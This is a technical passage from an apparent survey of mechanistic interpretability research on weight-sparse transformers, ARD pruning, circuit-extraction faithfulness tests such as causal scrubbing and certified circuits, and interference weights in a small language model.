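In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of width separately, using small networks that evaluate logical formulas like those of Bebchuk and Shavit. For one formula, with eight clauses of four variables each, they trained a dense network with eight neurons, split each neuron in two, divided its inputs between the halves and continued training. They also removed a few small weights to keep the number of non-zero weights the same. The original network reached 78.7% accuracy. Dividing the inputs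 at random raised this to 88.7%, and keeping the variables of each clause together raised it to 99.4%.

Random splitting helps mostly because it reduces interference between clauses. Two clauses can interfere fully in a neuron only if all eight of their variables are among its inputs. A random split sends each variable to a given half with probability 1/2, so all eight go there with probability 1/256. Splitting also doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of fully interfering pairs falls to 2/256, or 1/128, of what it was. Random splitting can also separate the variables of a single clause, which is why it works less well than a split that keeps each clause's variables together.

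The benefit was largest when many clauses had to share few neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. Wider networks with the same number of weights also did better at classifying images. Kong and colleagues did not test transformers, but their results make it more plausible that width itself, rather than some other feature of the larger models, helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

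### Applying sparsity to existing models

Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also want to use them to explain existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected the two with bridges before every attention and MLP layer, which translate activations in both directions. Training rewards accurate translation, and it also requires the models to be interchangeable, so that if one model runs up to some layer and the other does the rest, the predictions match those of the dense model alone.

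The sparse model has a channel for the type of quote. In one test, Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a double-quoted string and used a bridge to apply to the dense model the change that would switch this channel to a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar test, using a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as "if" or "while", had a weaker effect. Both channels evidently correspond to something that influences the dense model, but the dense model may compute it differently. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

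In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) decompose the weights of an existing model instead of training a separate sparse one. They replace a weight matrix W with a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small in this way raised its loss to 3.90, and fine-tuning the non-zero values then lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights, about 27 million, reached 3.45 but needed 2.9 billion tokens of text instead of 21 million.

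The circuits in Yan and colleagues' sparse-trained model also failed the test of necessity on two of four tasks, where ablating them did almost no harm or even helped. This is a reason to test necessity separately for every circuit, but it is weak evidence about the circuits that Gao and colleagues identified, because about a third of the weights in Yan and colleagues' model were non-zero and it had no activation sparsity.

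### Sparse attention and sparse activations

Other researchers have left the weights dense and made something else sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked on attention edges, the links through which one token receives information from another. They added a gate to every possible link, which opens with a probability that depends on the query and the key. They then trained existing models further to

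minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

where τ is a target close to the original loss. The program strengthens the pressure towards sparsity whenever the loss is below τ, and weakens it when the loss is above.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion weights, kept 0.44%, or one or two edges per token in each head on a text of 512 tokens. Its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29, so it gives the right token about 5% less probability on average. Circuits that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges than before. GPT-2, for example, needed 9 heads instead of 61 to copy a letter in a repeated sequence.

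This method works on much larger models than weight-sparse training does, but its zeros provide a weaker guarantee. The gates depend on the input, so a link that is absent on one text may appear on another, whereas a zero weight passes nothing on any text. The neurons also keep all their weights. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this guarantee of sparse interactions the main advantage of weight sparsity, despite its "terrible cost".

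In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made the activations sparse. Their five-layer model, released in October 2026, was trained on short children's stories, and only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active on any token. They scored 100 of its neurons by having a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to judge which other texts would activate it. These judgements were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons, so extra width without sparsity helped only a little.

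Korznikov and colleagues also found small circuits for single predictions. When the model continues "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", 11 neurons are enough to preserve 95% of the probability of that word. The circuit is incomplete, because the word keeps 20% of its original probability without these neurons. For 15 further prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons, though one prompt did not reach 95% even with 50. Each circuit explains one prompt, whereas those of Gao and colleagues cover a whole task. Each neuron still connects to all 256 residual channels, so the weights between neurons are no easier to follow.

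To test what happens when units are scarce, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the model's sparse layers, which had 8,192. A typical dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. The dense neuron they examined closely mixed four unrelated features, including body parts and expressions of time.

### How top-k sparsity differs from ARD

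None of the studies described so far trained a transformer with ARD and examined its circuits. The differences between top-k sparsity and ARD follow from their definitions, but any claim about how these differences would affect readability is an inference.

Top-k sparsity keeps the largest weights, up to a number that researchers choose. ARD applies a threshold to each weight, so the number it keeps depends on the data. Suppose three independent weights have estimates of 5, 3 and 0.4, with standard errors of 6, 0.5 and 0.1. Top-k sparsity with k = 2 keeps the weights of 5 and 3. ARD removes the weight of 5, because it is less than one standard error from zero, and keeps the other two. With a hundred times as much data, the standard errors would be a tenth as large. If the estimates stayed the same, ARD would then keep all three weights, while top-k sparsity would still keep two. In deep networks,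 the number of weights ARD keeps also depends on researchers' choices. Kharitonov and colleagues had to choose a cut-off and, for their larger network, weaken the penalty.

ARD can also keep more weights in some layers than in others, whereas Gao and colleagues keep the same fraction in every matrix. When Gale and colleagues removed 90% of a translation model's weights using variational dropout, whose penalty is close to that of variational ARD, more weights remained in the embeddings and MLP layers and fewer in the matrices that produce attention queries and values. Letting the fraction vary could affect readability by putting connections where a circuit needs them, but Gale and colleagues measured only translation quality.

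Gao and colleagues compared top-k sparsity with a method that learns how many weights to keep by penalizing the expected number of non-zero weights. On a small language task, the learned method had slightly higher loss than top-k at every level of sparsity. Strong penalties often switched off all of a model's weights, and the model stopped learning, so the researchers had to limit the penalty's effect. Molchanov and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied variational dropout to a large network with random starting weights. A transformer trained with ARD would probably need a similar safeguard, such as starting from a dense model.

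The methods may differ most in how they treat units. Gao and colleagues want many units with few connections each, and they try to leave every neuron at least four weights so that fewer neurons die. ARD with one precision per unit instead removes whole units. Other Bayesian methods do the same, including the one in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (2017), which uses a threshold to delete groups of weights. If sparse transformers are readable because they have surplus units, this form of ARD should make them less readable. The mixed neurons in the dense layer of Korznikov and colleagues also suggest this, although that layer was produced by imitation rather than by ARD.

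ARD with one precision per weight is closer to top-k sparsity. Its variational penalty is zero for any weight with a mean of zero, so it does not penalise a network for having many units. But a wider network has more irrelevant weights that could survive. Going from 1,000 channels and 1,000 neurons to 4,000 of each raises the number of possible weights from 1 million to 16 million. If one irrelevant weight in 1,000 survived, there would be about 16,000 spurious weights instead of 1,000. Top-k sparsity would keep the total at the chosen number, such as 40,000, although some of those weights could also be spurious.

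The training objectives also differ. Top-k training minimises the ordinary loss, with no penalty beyond routine weight decay on weights within the limit. It therefore doesn't push the model to use fewer weights than the limit allows, even if a task needs few. Variational ARD adds a penalty of ½ log(1 + μ²/σ²) nats for each weight, which removes weights that help too little. When Molchanov and colleagues trained a network on random labels, a similar penalty removed every weight, which top-k sparsity cannot do.

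The ARD penalty also discourages duplicate routes. A weight with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 has a penalty of 0.80 nats. Two parallel weights, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, have the same combined effect and uncertainty, but their total penalty is 1.10 nats. Weight decay penalises the pair less than the single weight, because the pair's squared means add up to 2 instead of 4. ARD might therefore have removed some of the redundant parts that Gao and colleagues had to leave out of the bracket-counting circuit by hand. Fewer duplicates would also make ablations easier to interpret.

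## A replication that found readable but unfaithful circuits

Gao and colleagues judged a circuit mainly by whether it still gave the right answers when they held everything outside the circuit at its average value. In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program posted a replication showing that a circuit can pass this kind of test and look easy to read, yet work differently from the model. The replication used the top-k method, not ARD, to make its models sparse, but an auditor could face the same problem in any sparse network.

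### Three tasks about short stories

The researcher trained dense and weight-sparse transformers on a collection of simple stories and looked for circuits for three tasks. In the pronoun task, a named person does something in the prompt, and the model has to continue with "he" or "she". In the two-name task, the model has to continue a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. In the punctuation task, the model has to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

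The search for circuits closely followed that of Gao and colleagues, except that it set the nodes outside the circuit to zero instead of to their averages, because this usually gave much smaller circuits at the same task loss.

On the two tasks involving names, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, in line with the sixteenfold difference that Gao and colleagues reported. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the reduction was smaller.

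The circuits also looked readable. In one circuit for the two-name task, an attention head has one value node that detects male names and another that detects female names. The head attends mostly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is. Its output therefore reflects the gender of the first name and lowers the score of "him" when that name is female.

### Four signs of unfaithfulness

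The researcher then changed the pronoun task into a nonsense one, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right word a probability of over 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so a circuit's size gives some warning, but 30 nodes is still small.

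A search can do this because choosing nodes is a way of fitting data. If a model has 10,000 nodes, there are about 2²⁹¹ ways to choose 30 of them. The task used only ten names, so the search had to fit only ten yes-or-no facts. Earlier studies of image networks had found, by searching, subsets that performed well even in networks with random weights.

A circuit for the real pronoun task had a different fault. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token back to the name. The circuit contained none of the query or key nodes that direct this attention, so its head weighted all tokens equally. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. An auditor reading this circuit would conclude that the model does not need to locate the name, although locating it is a central part of what the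 model does.

Some nodes also changed their meaning when the search removed the others. One node was negative for female names in the circuit but positive for male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not, so it could not have helped the full model choose the right punctuation.

The most serious failure for an audit was on new inputs. In every prompt that the researcher used to find circuits for the two-name task, the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender, or the one opposite to the second name's gender. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. If Leo is at the store and Samuel urges someone, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

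The full model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender prompts, so it could not have been choosing the pronoun by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. The researcher ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. They met the target on the prompts used to find them, but predicted the opposite pronoun from the full model on prompts that differ in only one name.

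### How a wrong circuit can give the right answers

One explanation is that the effects of ablations can cancel. Suppose three parts of a model add 4, 3 and −3 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 4. Removing the second or third part alone changes the score by 3, but removing both changes nothing, so a circuit with only the first part seems complete. If the third part is inactive on another input, the model's score is 7 while the circuit still gives 4. A large model has a huge number of such combinations, and a search that rewards small circuits will tend to find them.

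Layer normalisation provides another explanation. Before its final step, a transformer divides the residual stream by the stream's length. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 10. The rest of the stream is at right angles to that direction and has a length of 24. The stream's length is then √(10² + 24²) = 26, so after the division the useful part is 10/26, or 0.38. Now suppose the circuit keeps only two of the 20 nodes, which add 1 in total, and the rest of the stream shrinks to 2.4. The stream's length is now 2.6, so the useful part is again 0.38, and two nodes appear as effective as 20 because the normalisation scales up what remains.

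The researcher tested this by making the pruned model divide by the same number as the full model, which in the example would leave only 1/26, or 0.04. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On same-gender prompts, they behaved more like the full model in the larger of two models, but less like it in the smaller one. The result in the smaller model surprised the researcher and may reflect an unlucky choice of search settings. Fixing the normalisation therefore removes one way for unfaithful circuits to reach a low loss, but it does not make the circuits faithful.

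### What the replication counts against

The researcher attributes the unfaithful circuits to the extraction method rather than to sparse training. The experiments show that this search can report a simple mechanism that the model does not use, but weight-sparse models may still have simple mechanisms. The comparison between sparse and dense models is less reliable as a result, because it measures the sizes of circuits found by such a search. The researcher suggests repeating the comparison with a search that rewards faithfulness.

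The results also do not carry over directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because zero ablation may have caused some of the failures. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a node rather than a neutral one. The researcher came to think that using averages instead of zero might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

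Gao and colleagues accepted that mean ablation is a lenient test, but argued that it was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because pushing a model into an unusual state should harm its performance far more often than help it. This is reasonable for a typical ablation, but a search compares many ablations and keeps those with the lowest loss, so it can select the rare ones that happen to help. Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted each pruned model's final scores to fit the task, and were unsure whether this was justified. Like layer normalisation, such rescaling can magnify a weak signal.

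Their bracket-counting circuit has better support, because it predicted mistakes that the unpruned model then made. A circuit that works only when the rest of the model is missing would be unlikely to predict those mistakes.

### Causal scrubbing

The stricter test that Gao and colleagues recommend comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). An auditor states which parts of the network matter and what each represents. A program then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if this explanation is right.

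In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers and must output whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. If so, A should be in the same state for the input (5, 6, 7) as for (8, 0, 4), because both begin with a number above 3. The program can therefore run the network on one input with A's activation from the other, and can replace C's activation with one from any input. It makes many such replacements at once, working back from the output, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

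Replacing activations with values from other inputs has an advantage over replacing them with zeros or averages. The network may work only if a part has roughly its usual activation, even when that part carries no information about the task. A value from a random input keeps the activation in its usual range and removes only its connection with the present input. In the two-name task, this should expose a circuit that ignores the first name, because the nodes that detect that name would take their values from other prompts and favour the wrong pronoun in about half the cases.

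Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. An explanation of which heads matter and how some of them work preserved 84 to 88% of the performance. A more detailed explanation, tested with activations drawn from up to 51 inputs at once, preserved 72%. For a two-layer language model that continues repeated sequences, the widely accepted explanation preserved only 35%. The test helped the researchers find and fill gaps in that explanation, and allowing information to flow along more paths raised the figure to 86%.

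An explanation can pass causal scrubbing and still be wrong, because the test cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. On the opposite-gender prompts, a node that detects a female first name has the same activations as one that detects a male second name, so either description would pass. The test can also overrate an explanation that omits parts that only suppress an answer, like the part that added −3 in the earlier example.

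One of the method's developers later wrote that it was by far the most reasonable measure of an explanation, but that its main contribution had been negative results. These led the group to abandon interpretability research. The developer doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and would rather judge methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Another researcher replied that explanations of some toy models, such as networks that do modular arithmetic, had held up well. Judging methods by practical usefulness suits an auditor looking for a fault better than one who has to rule it out.

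### Random and adversarial ablations

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler components, replied to the replication that pruning had caused similar trouble in that work. The researcher proposed removing random or deliberately chosen subsets of the nodes outside a circuit instead of always removing all of them. In the example with contributions of 4, 3 and −3, suppose the program keeps or removes each of the last two parts at random. Half the time it removes exactly one, and the score becomes 1 or 7 instead of 4. An adversary, a program that searches for the most damaging subset to remove, would find such a case every time.

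In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple components that each read one pattern of activations and write another. They then trained the components so that few are needed on any one input and the output stays nearly the same when an adversary wholly or partly removes any combination of the others. Removing all the others at once could be harmless even if some of them affect the output, because their effects may cancel out.

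The adversary needs limits, because it could break even a faithful explanation by exploiting random noise on a particular input. It therefore chooses what to remove once for a whole batch of inputs, and each part is removed only where the explanation counts it as unneeded. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues used their findings to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. This tests an explanation on the model itself, though they say much work remains before anyone understands how networks use their weights.

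### Whether repeated searches find the same circuit

Because 77 successful runs can produce circuits that behave quite differently, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard's *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first posted in October 2025) is relevant here. They measured how stable circuits are on three standard tasks in three language models with dense weights. They randomly resampled the prompts in each dataset 100 times and used each resample to search for a circuit. They then compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either.

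The average index was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The circuits also disagreed with the full model on an average of 44% of inputs, so they were often unfaithful as well as unstable. Rewording the prompts had less effect: the average index was 0.80, and the circuits disagreed with the full model on 15% of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

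Changing the search settings could matter even more. On a task about choosing a later year, two versions of the search found circuits with 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, for an index of 0.086. The two circuits disagreed with the model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs. A researcher who ran only one version would have no reason to suspect that the other circuit existed.

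Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data could not single out one circuit. Instability may come from limited data or from approximations in the search, both of which researchers can reduce. But part of it comes from variation between inputs. Even when Méloux and colleagues calculated the effect of each edge exactly, it typically varied from one input to another by about half its average size.

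In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion, at least for one simple behaviour. They studied how five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, copy a word from an earlier repeated sequence. They varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges recurred in all three searches with words of the same frequency. But a circuit from one search was about as accurate on another search's data, with a ratio between 0.99 and 1.02.

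The circuits for common and rare words also looked different, as if the model handled the two separately. Makou and colleagues tested this by adding the edges found for only one frequency to a shared core. These edges helped almost as much with words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five datasets recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strictest core lacked. When the researchers trained small networks that used two separate mechanisms, the same tests detected the difference.

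Two circuits that share few edges can therefore describe the same mechanism, so a low Jaccard index alone does not show that either is wrong. But the replication's same-gender prompts show that circuits can agree on the original prompts and disagree on others. Makou and colleagues changed the words of their prompts but kept the structure, so their results cannot rule out such disagreements on prompts with a different structure.

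Their results also depended on how they tested a circuit. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Doing this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. An auditor who reads a diagram with a few connections should therefore check that the test used only those connections.

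### Circuits with mathematical guarantees

All these tests use samples, so they can miss an input on which the circuit and the full network differ. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use software that can prove statements about every input in a continuous region. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input, and use the software to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount. The search removes a part of the circuit only if the proof still succeeds without it.

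They compared this with an ordinary search that checks only sampled inputs. The table gives the average circuit size in units, how often the sampled circuits stayed close to the network throughout small regions around the given images, and the average time for a certified search.

| Images | Size, sampled search | Sampled circuits that held (%) | Size, certified search | Time, certified search (minutes) |
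|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5 | 19.2 | 50 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2 | 15.8 | 10 |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 17 |
| Airport taxiways | 5.8 | 9.5 | 6.8 | 3 |

The certified circuits held in every case and were only slightly larger. The sampled search took less than a third of a second on average. Hadad and colleagues also tested whether circuits still held when the activations outside them changed. The certified circuits always did, but circuits found by replacing activations with zeros or averages did in only 33 to 63% of cases.

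These networks were small image classifiers, and existing proof software cannot handle the largest current models. The guarantee also applies only to the chosen region, so a certificate for opposite-gender prompts would not cover same-gender ones.

A guarantee does not make a circuit unique either. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a network combines six parts by XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The network's output always equals its second input, x₂. One circuit is a single part that computes x₂. Another consists of two other parts, which compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ and together give x₂. Both circuits match the network on every possible input, although they share no parts.

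### The consequences for ARD

This problem can arise when an auditor explains one behaviour by extracting a smaller circuit from the network that ARD produces. ARD's own deletions do not cause it if that network is the one people use.

Having fewer parts makes the extraction easier to check, but many wrong circuits are still possible. If ARD cut the 10,000 nodes of the earlier example to 1,000, the number of possible 30-node circuits would fall from about 2²⁹¹ to about 2¹⁹¹. The sparse models in the replication had already lost most of their weights, and the search still found wrong circuits in them.

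ARD may remove some opportunities for cancellation. Suppose two weights of 3 and −3 multiply identical features, so they always cancel, and each has a variance of 1. The variational penalty on the pair is 2 × ½ log 10, or 2.3 nats, and deleting both removes this penalty without changing the fit. But if the weights cancel only on the prompts an auditor studies, and help the model elsewhere, ARD may favor keeping them. No one has measured whether circuits extracted from ARD networks are more faithful.

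Using ARD to extract the circuit would not solve the two-name problem. On the opposite-gender prompts, the gender of the first name and the opposite of the second name's gender are the same feature, so the evidence could not distinguish them. An auditor has to look for inputs on which the candidates differ. One way is to run the extraction many times, find prompts on which the resulting circuits give different outputs, and run the whole network on those prompts.

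## Reading surviving weights one at a time

A search for circuits can produce a set of parts that works only for the prompts the researchers chose. An auditor could instead describe each surviving weight separately, across all the text the model normally handles. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 workshop paper, presents an automated way to do this for transformers made sparse by keeping only the largest weights. A longer version from July 2026 gives the details and applies a stricter test.

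### Descriptions of when a weight matters

A program runs the model with and without the weight on a large body of text and finds the positions where removing the weight changes the predictions most. A language model reads these positions and proposes 100 descriptions of when the weight matters. Each description is a few lines of code that look at a token and its neighbours and return true or false. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' sparse code model, the best description was that the current token is "import" or "from".

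To score a description, the program removes the weight everywhere, then restores it only where the description is true and, in a second test, only where it is false. If the description is good, restoring the weight undoes nearly all the damage in the first test and hardly any in the second. For the weight above, the figures were 100% and 0%. A weight counts as interpretable if, for its best description, the first figure is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and the description is true at no more than half of all positions. A description that picked half the positions at random would score about 50% on both tests and fail.

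The program then scores the descriptions again on new text. The table shows how many non-zero weights passed in two sparse and two dense transformers.

| Models | Passed on one sample of new text (%) | Passed reliably on repeated samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 17 to 35 | 12 to 31 |
| Dense | 5 to 9 | Close to 0 |

The workshop paper gives the figures for a single sample. For the longer version, the researchers drew ten separate samples and counted a weight as passing only if its score was reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. In Pythia-70M, a small dense model, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from sample to sample, compared with 90% in the sparse code model and 85% in the sparse story model used in the replication. Most of the dense models' earlier passes were evidently due to chance.

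These percentages also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Changing the language model moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the sparse models always did better than the dense ones. The comparison between them is therefore more reliable than any single rate.

The researchers add that most of a sparse model's parameters are explained if one counts the zeros, which need no explanation. This is true, but it follows almost entirely from the sparsity. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, 99.9% of the weights count as explained even if nobody understands any of the non-zero ones.

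### Inside a neuron that detects numbers

One neuron in the code model is active mainly on numeric tokens, so an auditor who looked only at its activations would label it a digit detector. That label is correct, but the neuron combines several narrower signals that an auditor can tell apart only by examining the weights. The neuron has nine non-zero input weights, and the program found a separate description for each. Some matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit numbers, and others for digits in general.

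The two views differ more for a neuron in the sparse story model. This neuron is most active on verbs of speech such as "whispered", and most negative on "is" and "are". Of its 86 input weights, the researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six matter on verbs of speech, three on verbs of thought, and seven on commas and full stops. The punctuation weights explain much of the negative response to "is" and "are", because these words often come just after a comma or full stop in the stories. The effects of the other 66 weights were too small to measure.

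Some weights fail only because the permitted descriptions are too simple. One weight in the circuit that closes strings stops the model from closing a string too early. When descriptions could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, and the pass mark is 0.75. It scored so low because you can't tell from a quotation mark alone whether it opens or closes a string. Once descriptions could refer to tokens up to eight positions back, the score rose to 0.83. Descriptions still could not easily express meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so the pass rates are lower bounds.

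The most important limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the descriptions identify when a weight matters but not what it computes. An auditor who knows that a weight matters after "from" still doesn't know whether it makes the name of a particular software package more or less likely. The new text also came from the same kind of source as the original text, so the test does not show whether the descriptions hold on unusual inputs. Because the program removes one weight at a time, it can miss a weight if another weight does the same thing.

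ARD could make this approach harder to apply, because it may keep weights whose effects are too small to describe. The researchers treat effects below 0.00001 nats per token as too small to score reliably. ARD's threshold of half a nat, averaged over a million training tokens, is a twentieth of that. Nobody has yet applied the method to a network trained with ARD.

### Weights that exist only because of compression

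Superposition may explain the poor results for dense transformers. When a network squeezes many features into few units, connections can appear between unrelated features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied such connections in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters that they trained at Anthropic on English text and code.

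The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and represents each with a list of 256 numbers. A second list of 256 numbers for each token determines how its score as the next token depends on the residual stream. The direct effect of an input token on another token's score, which Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight, is the dot product of the input token's first list and the other token's second list. The 16.8 million virtual weights are computed from only about 2.1 million stored numbers, so training can't set each one separately. Changing one number in a token's first list to strengthen a useful connection also changes that token's effect on every other token's score.

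The researchers wanted readable units at both ends of every connection, so they replaced the neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a separate network that learns to imitate an MLP layer using features that are mostly inactive. They added a correction term to make up for the transcoder's errors. The 2.9 million parameters expanded into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and next-token scores. The researchers define an interference weight as one that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

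The paper's main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. When the last token so far is "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Yet the largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to a next-token score is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The three routes through the model also have different top-scoring tokens, which are "Mrs" for the direct route (combining the token and its position), "ely" for the attention heads and "ATION" for the MLP layer. The model predicts "E" because all three routes also give it a fairly high score.

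### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a virtual weight w that acts directly on the score of one token, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the weight's source, p is the probability that the model gives to the target token, and the average covers all positions in the text. The result is in nats per token.

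Suppose the source token makes up one in 1,000 tokens of the text. A weight of 2 towards a word with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of ½ × 4 × 0.16/1,000, or 0.00032 nats. A weight of 4 towards a word with a probability of 0.01% has an effectiveness of 0.0000008 nats. The second weight is twice as large but 400 times less effective, because it promotes a word to which the rest of the model assigns almost no probability.

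Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative value. It is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but estimating it takes far more computation because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The researchers needed about a billion tokens to estimate it for a sample of weights.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". It is also harmful, because any probability it adds to "utions" after "IN" is wasted. When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other leading tokens were also plausible endings in capital letters.

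A feature's largest weights can be a good guide to what it does, but they can also mislead. A feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights towards pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest weights towards Arabic script. A third feature, active on line breaks in code, has its largest incoming weights from positions in the text. A second set of position weights, acting through attention, almost exactly cancels them, so an auditor who looked only at the first set might wrongly conclude that the feature depends on position. The weights that distinguish line breaks from other spaces are mostly negative ones that keep the feature off.

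Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. The most effective weights are nearly all helpful, and in each family of virtual weights the most effective helpful one is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness the two are mixed, so no cut-off separates them.

The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed the least effective weights.

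| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.07 |

Removing 70% of the virtual weights reduced performance very little, but the remaining model still had 34 times as many weights as the original model had parameters. With only 1% of the virtual weights left, roughly as many as the original model's parameters, performance was much worse.

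A better measure of importance would probably not change this, because so many of the virtual weights are useful. In a random sample of 7,765, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which implies about 158 million in the whole model. Many of these help only slightly, and some of the estimates are uncertain. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, which is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters.

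### Comparison with the score for pruning ARD networks

Effectiveness is closely related to the score that Dhahri and colleagues use to prune networks trained with ARD. That score is (H + α)w², where H is the curvature of the loss and α the prior precision. For a weight in a final layer that feeds one class score, their approximation of H equals the sum of s² p(1 − p) over the N training examples. Half the score is therefore

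N × effectiveness + ½ αw²

When the data constrain a weight much more tightly than the prior does, the second term is small and the two measures rank weights in nearly the same order. Turner and colleagues also trace effectiveness back to older pruning methods based on curvature.

The results for virtual weights do not carry over directly to ARD, because ARD acts on weights that training can set freely. Such a weight should seldom be harmful on the training data, since training would have reduced it. A virtual weight can stay harmful because the stored numbers that produce it also serve useful connections. ARD could not delete the connection from "IN" to "utions" alone, because it could delete only stored numbers, each of which contributes to thousands of virtual weights.

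The experiment also shows that many individually negligible weights can matter together. Removing any one of the least effective 85% would change the total log-probability of the 98 million training tokens by less than about 0.08 nats, below the half nat that ARD requires. Yet removing them all lowered the log-probability by 0.07 nats per token, or about 7 million nats over the same amount of text. ARD would partly avoid such losses because it refits the remaining weights as it deletes others.

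Neither effectiveness nor the ARD score identifies what a weight does. A weight that helps complete chemical names and one that helps complete surnames get the same score if they change the predictions by the same amount. An auditor can use either score to decide which weights to examine first, but still has to find out what those weights do.

### Components built from many weights

Turner and colleagues suspect that the real difficulty is the units they chose, because the same computation can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another. Suppose a matrix connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs, and every output receives some multiple of the same weighted sum of the inputs. Such a matrix has rank one. All million weights may be non-zero, and ARD with one precision per weight may find none to delete, but 2,000 numbers are enough to describe the matrix, one for each input and one for each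 output.

Parameter decomposition looks for simple pieces of this kind in an existing network. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed that the pieces should add up to the network's original weights, that the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and that each should be as simple as possible. If a network uses many neurons across several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue, all the weights involved could form a single piece.

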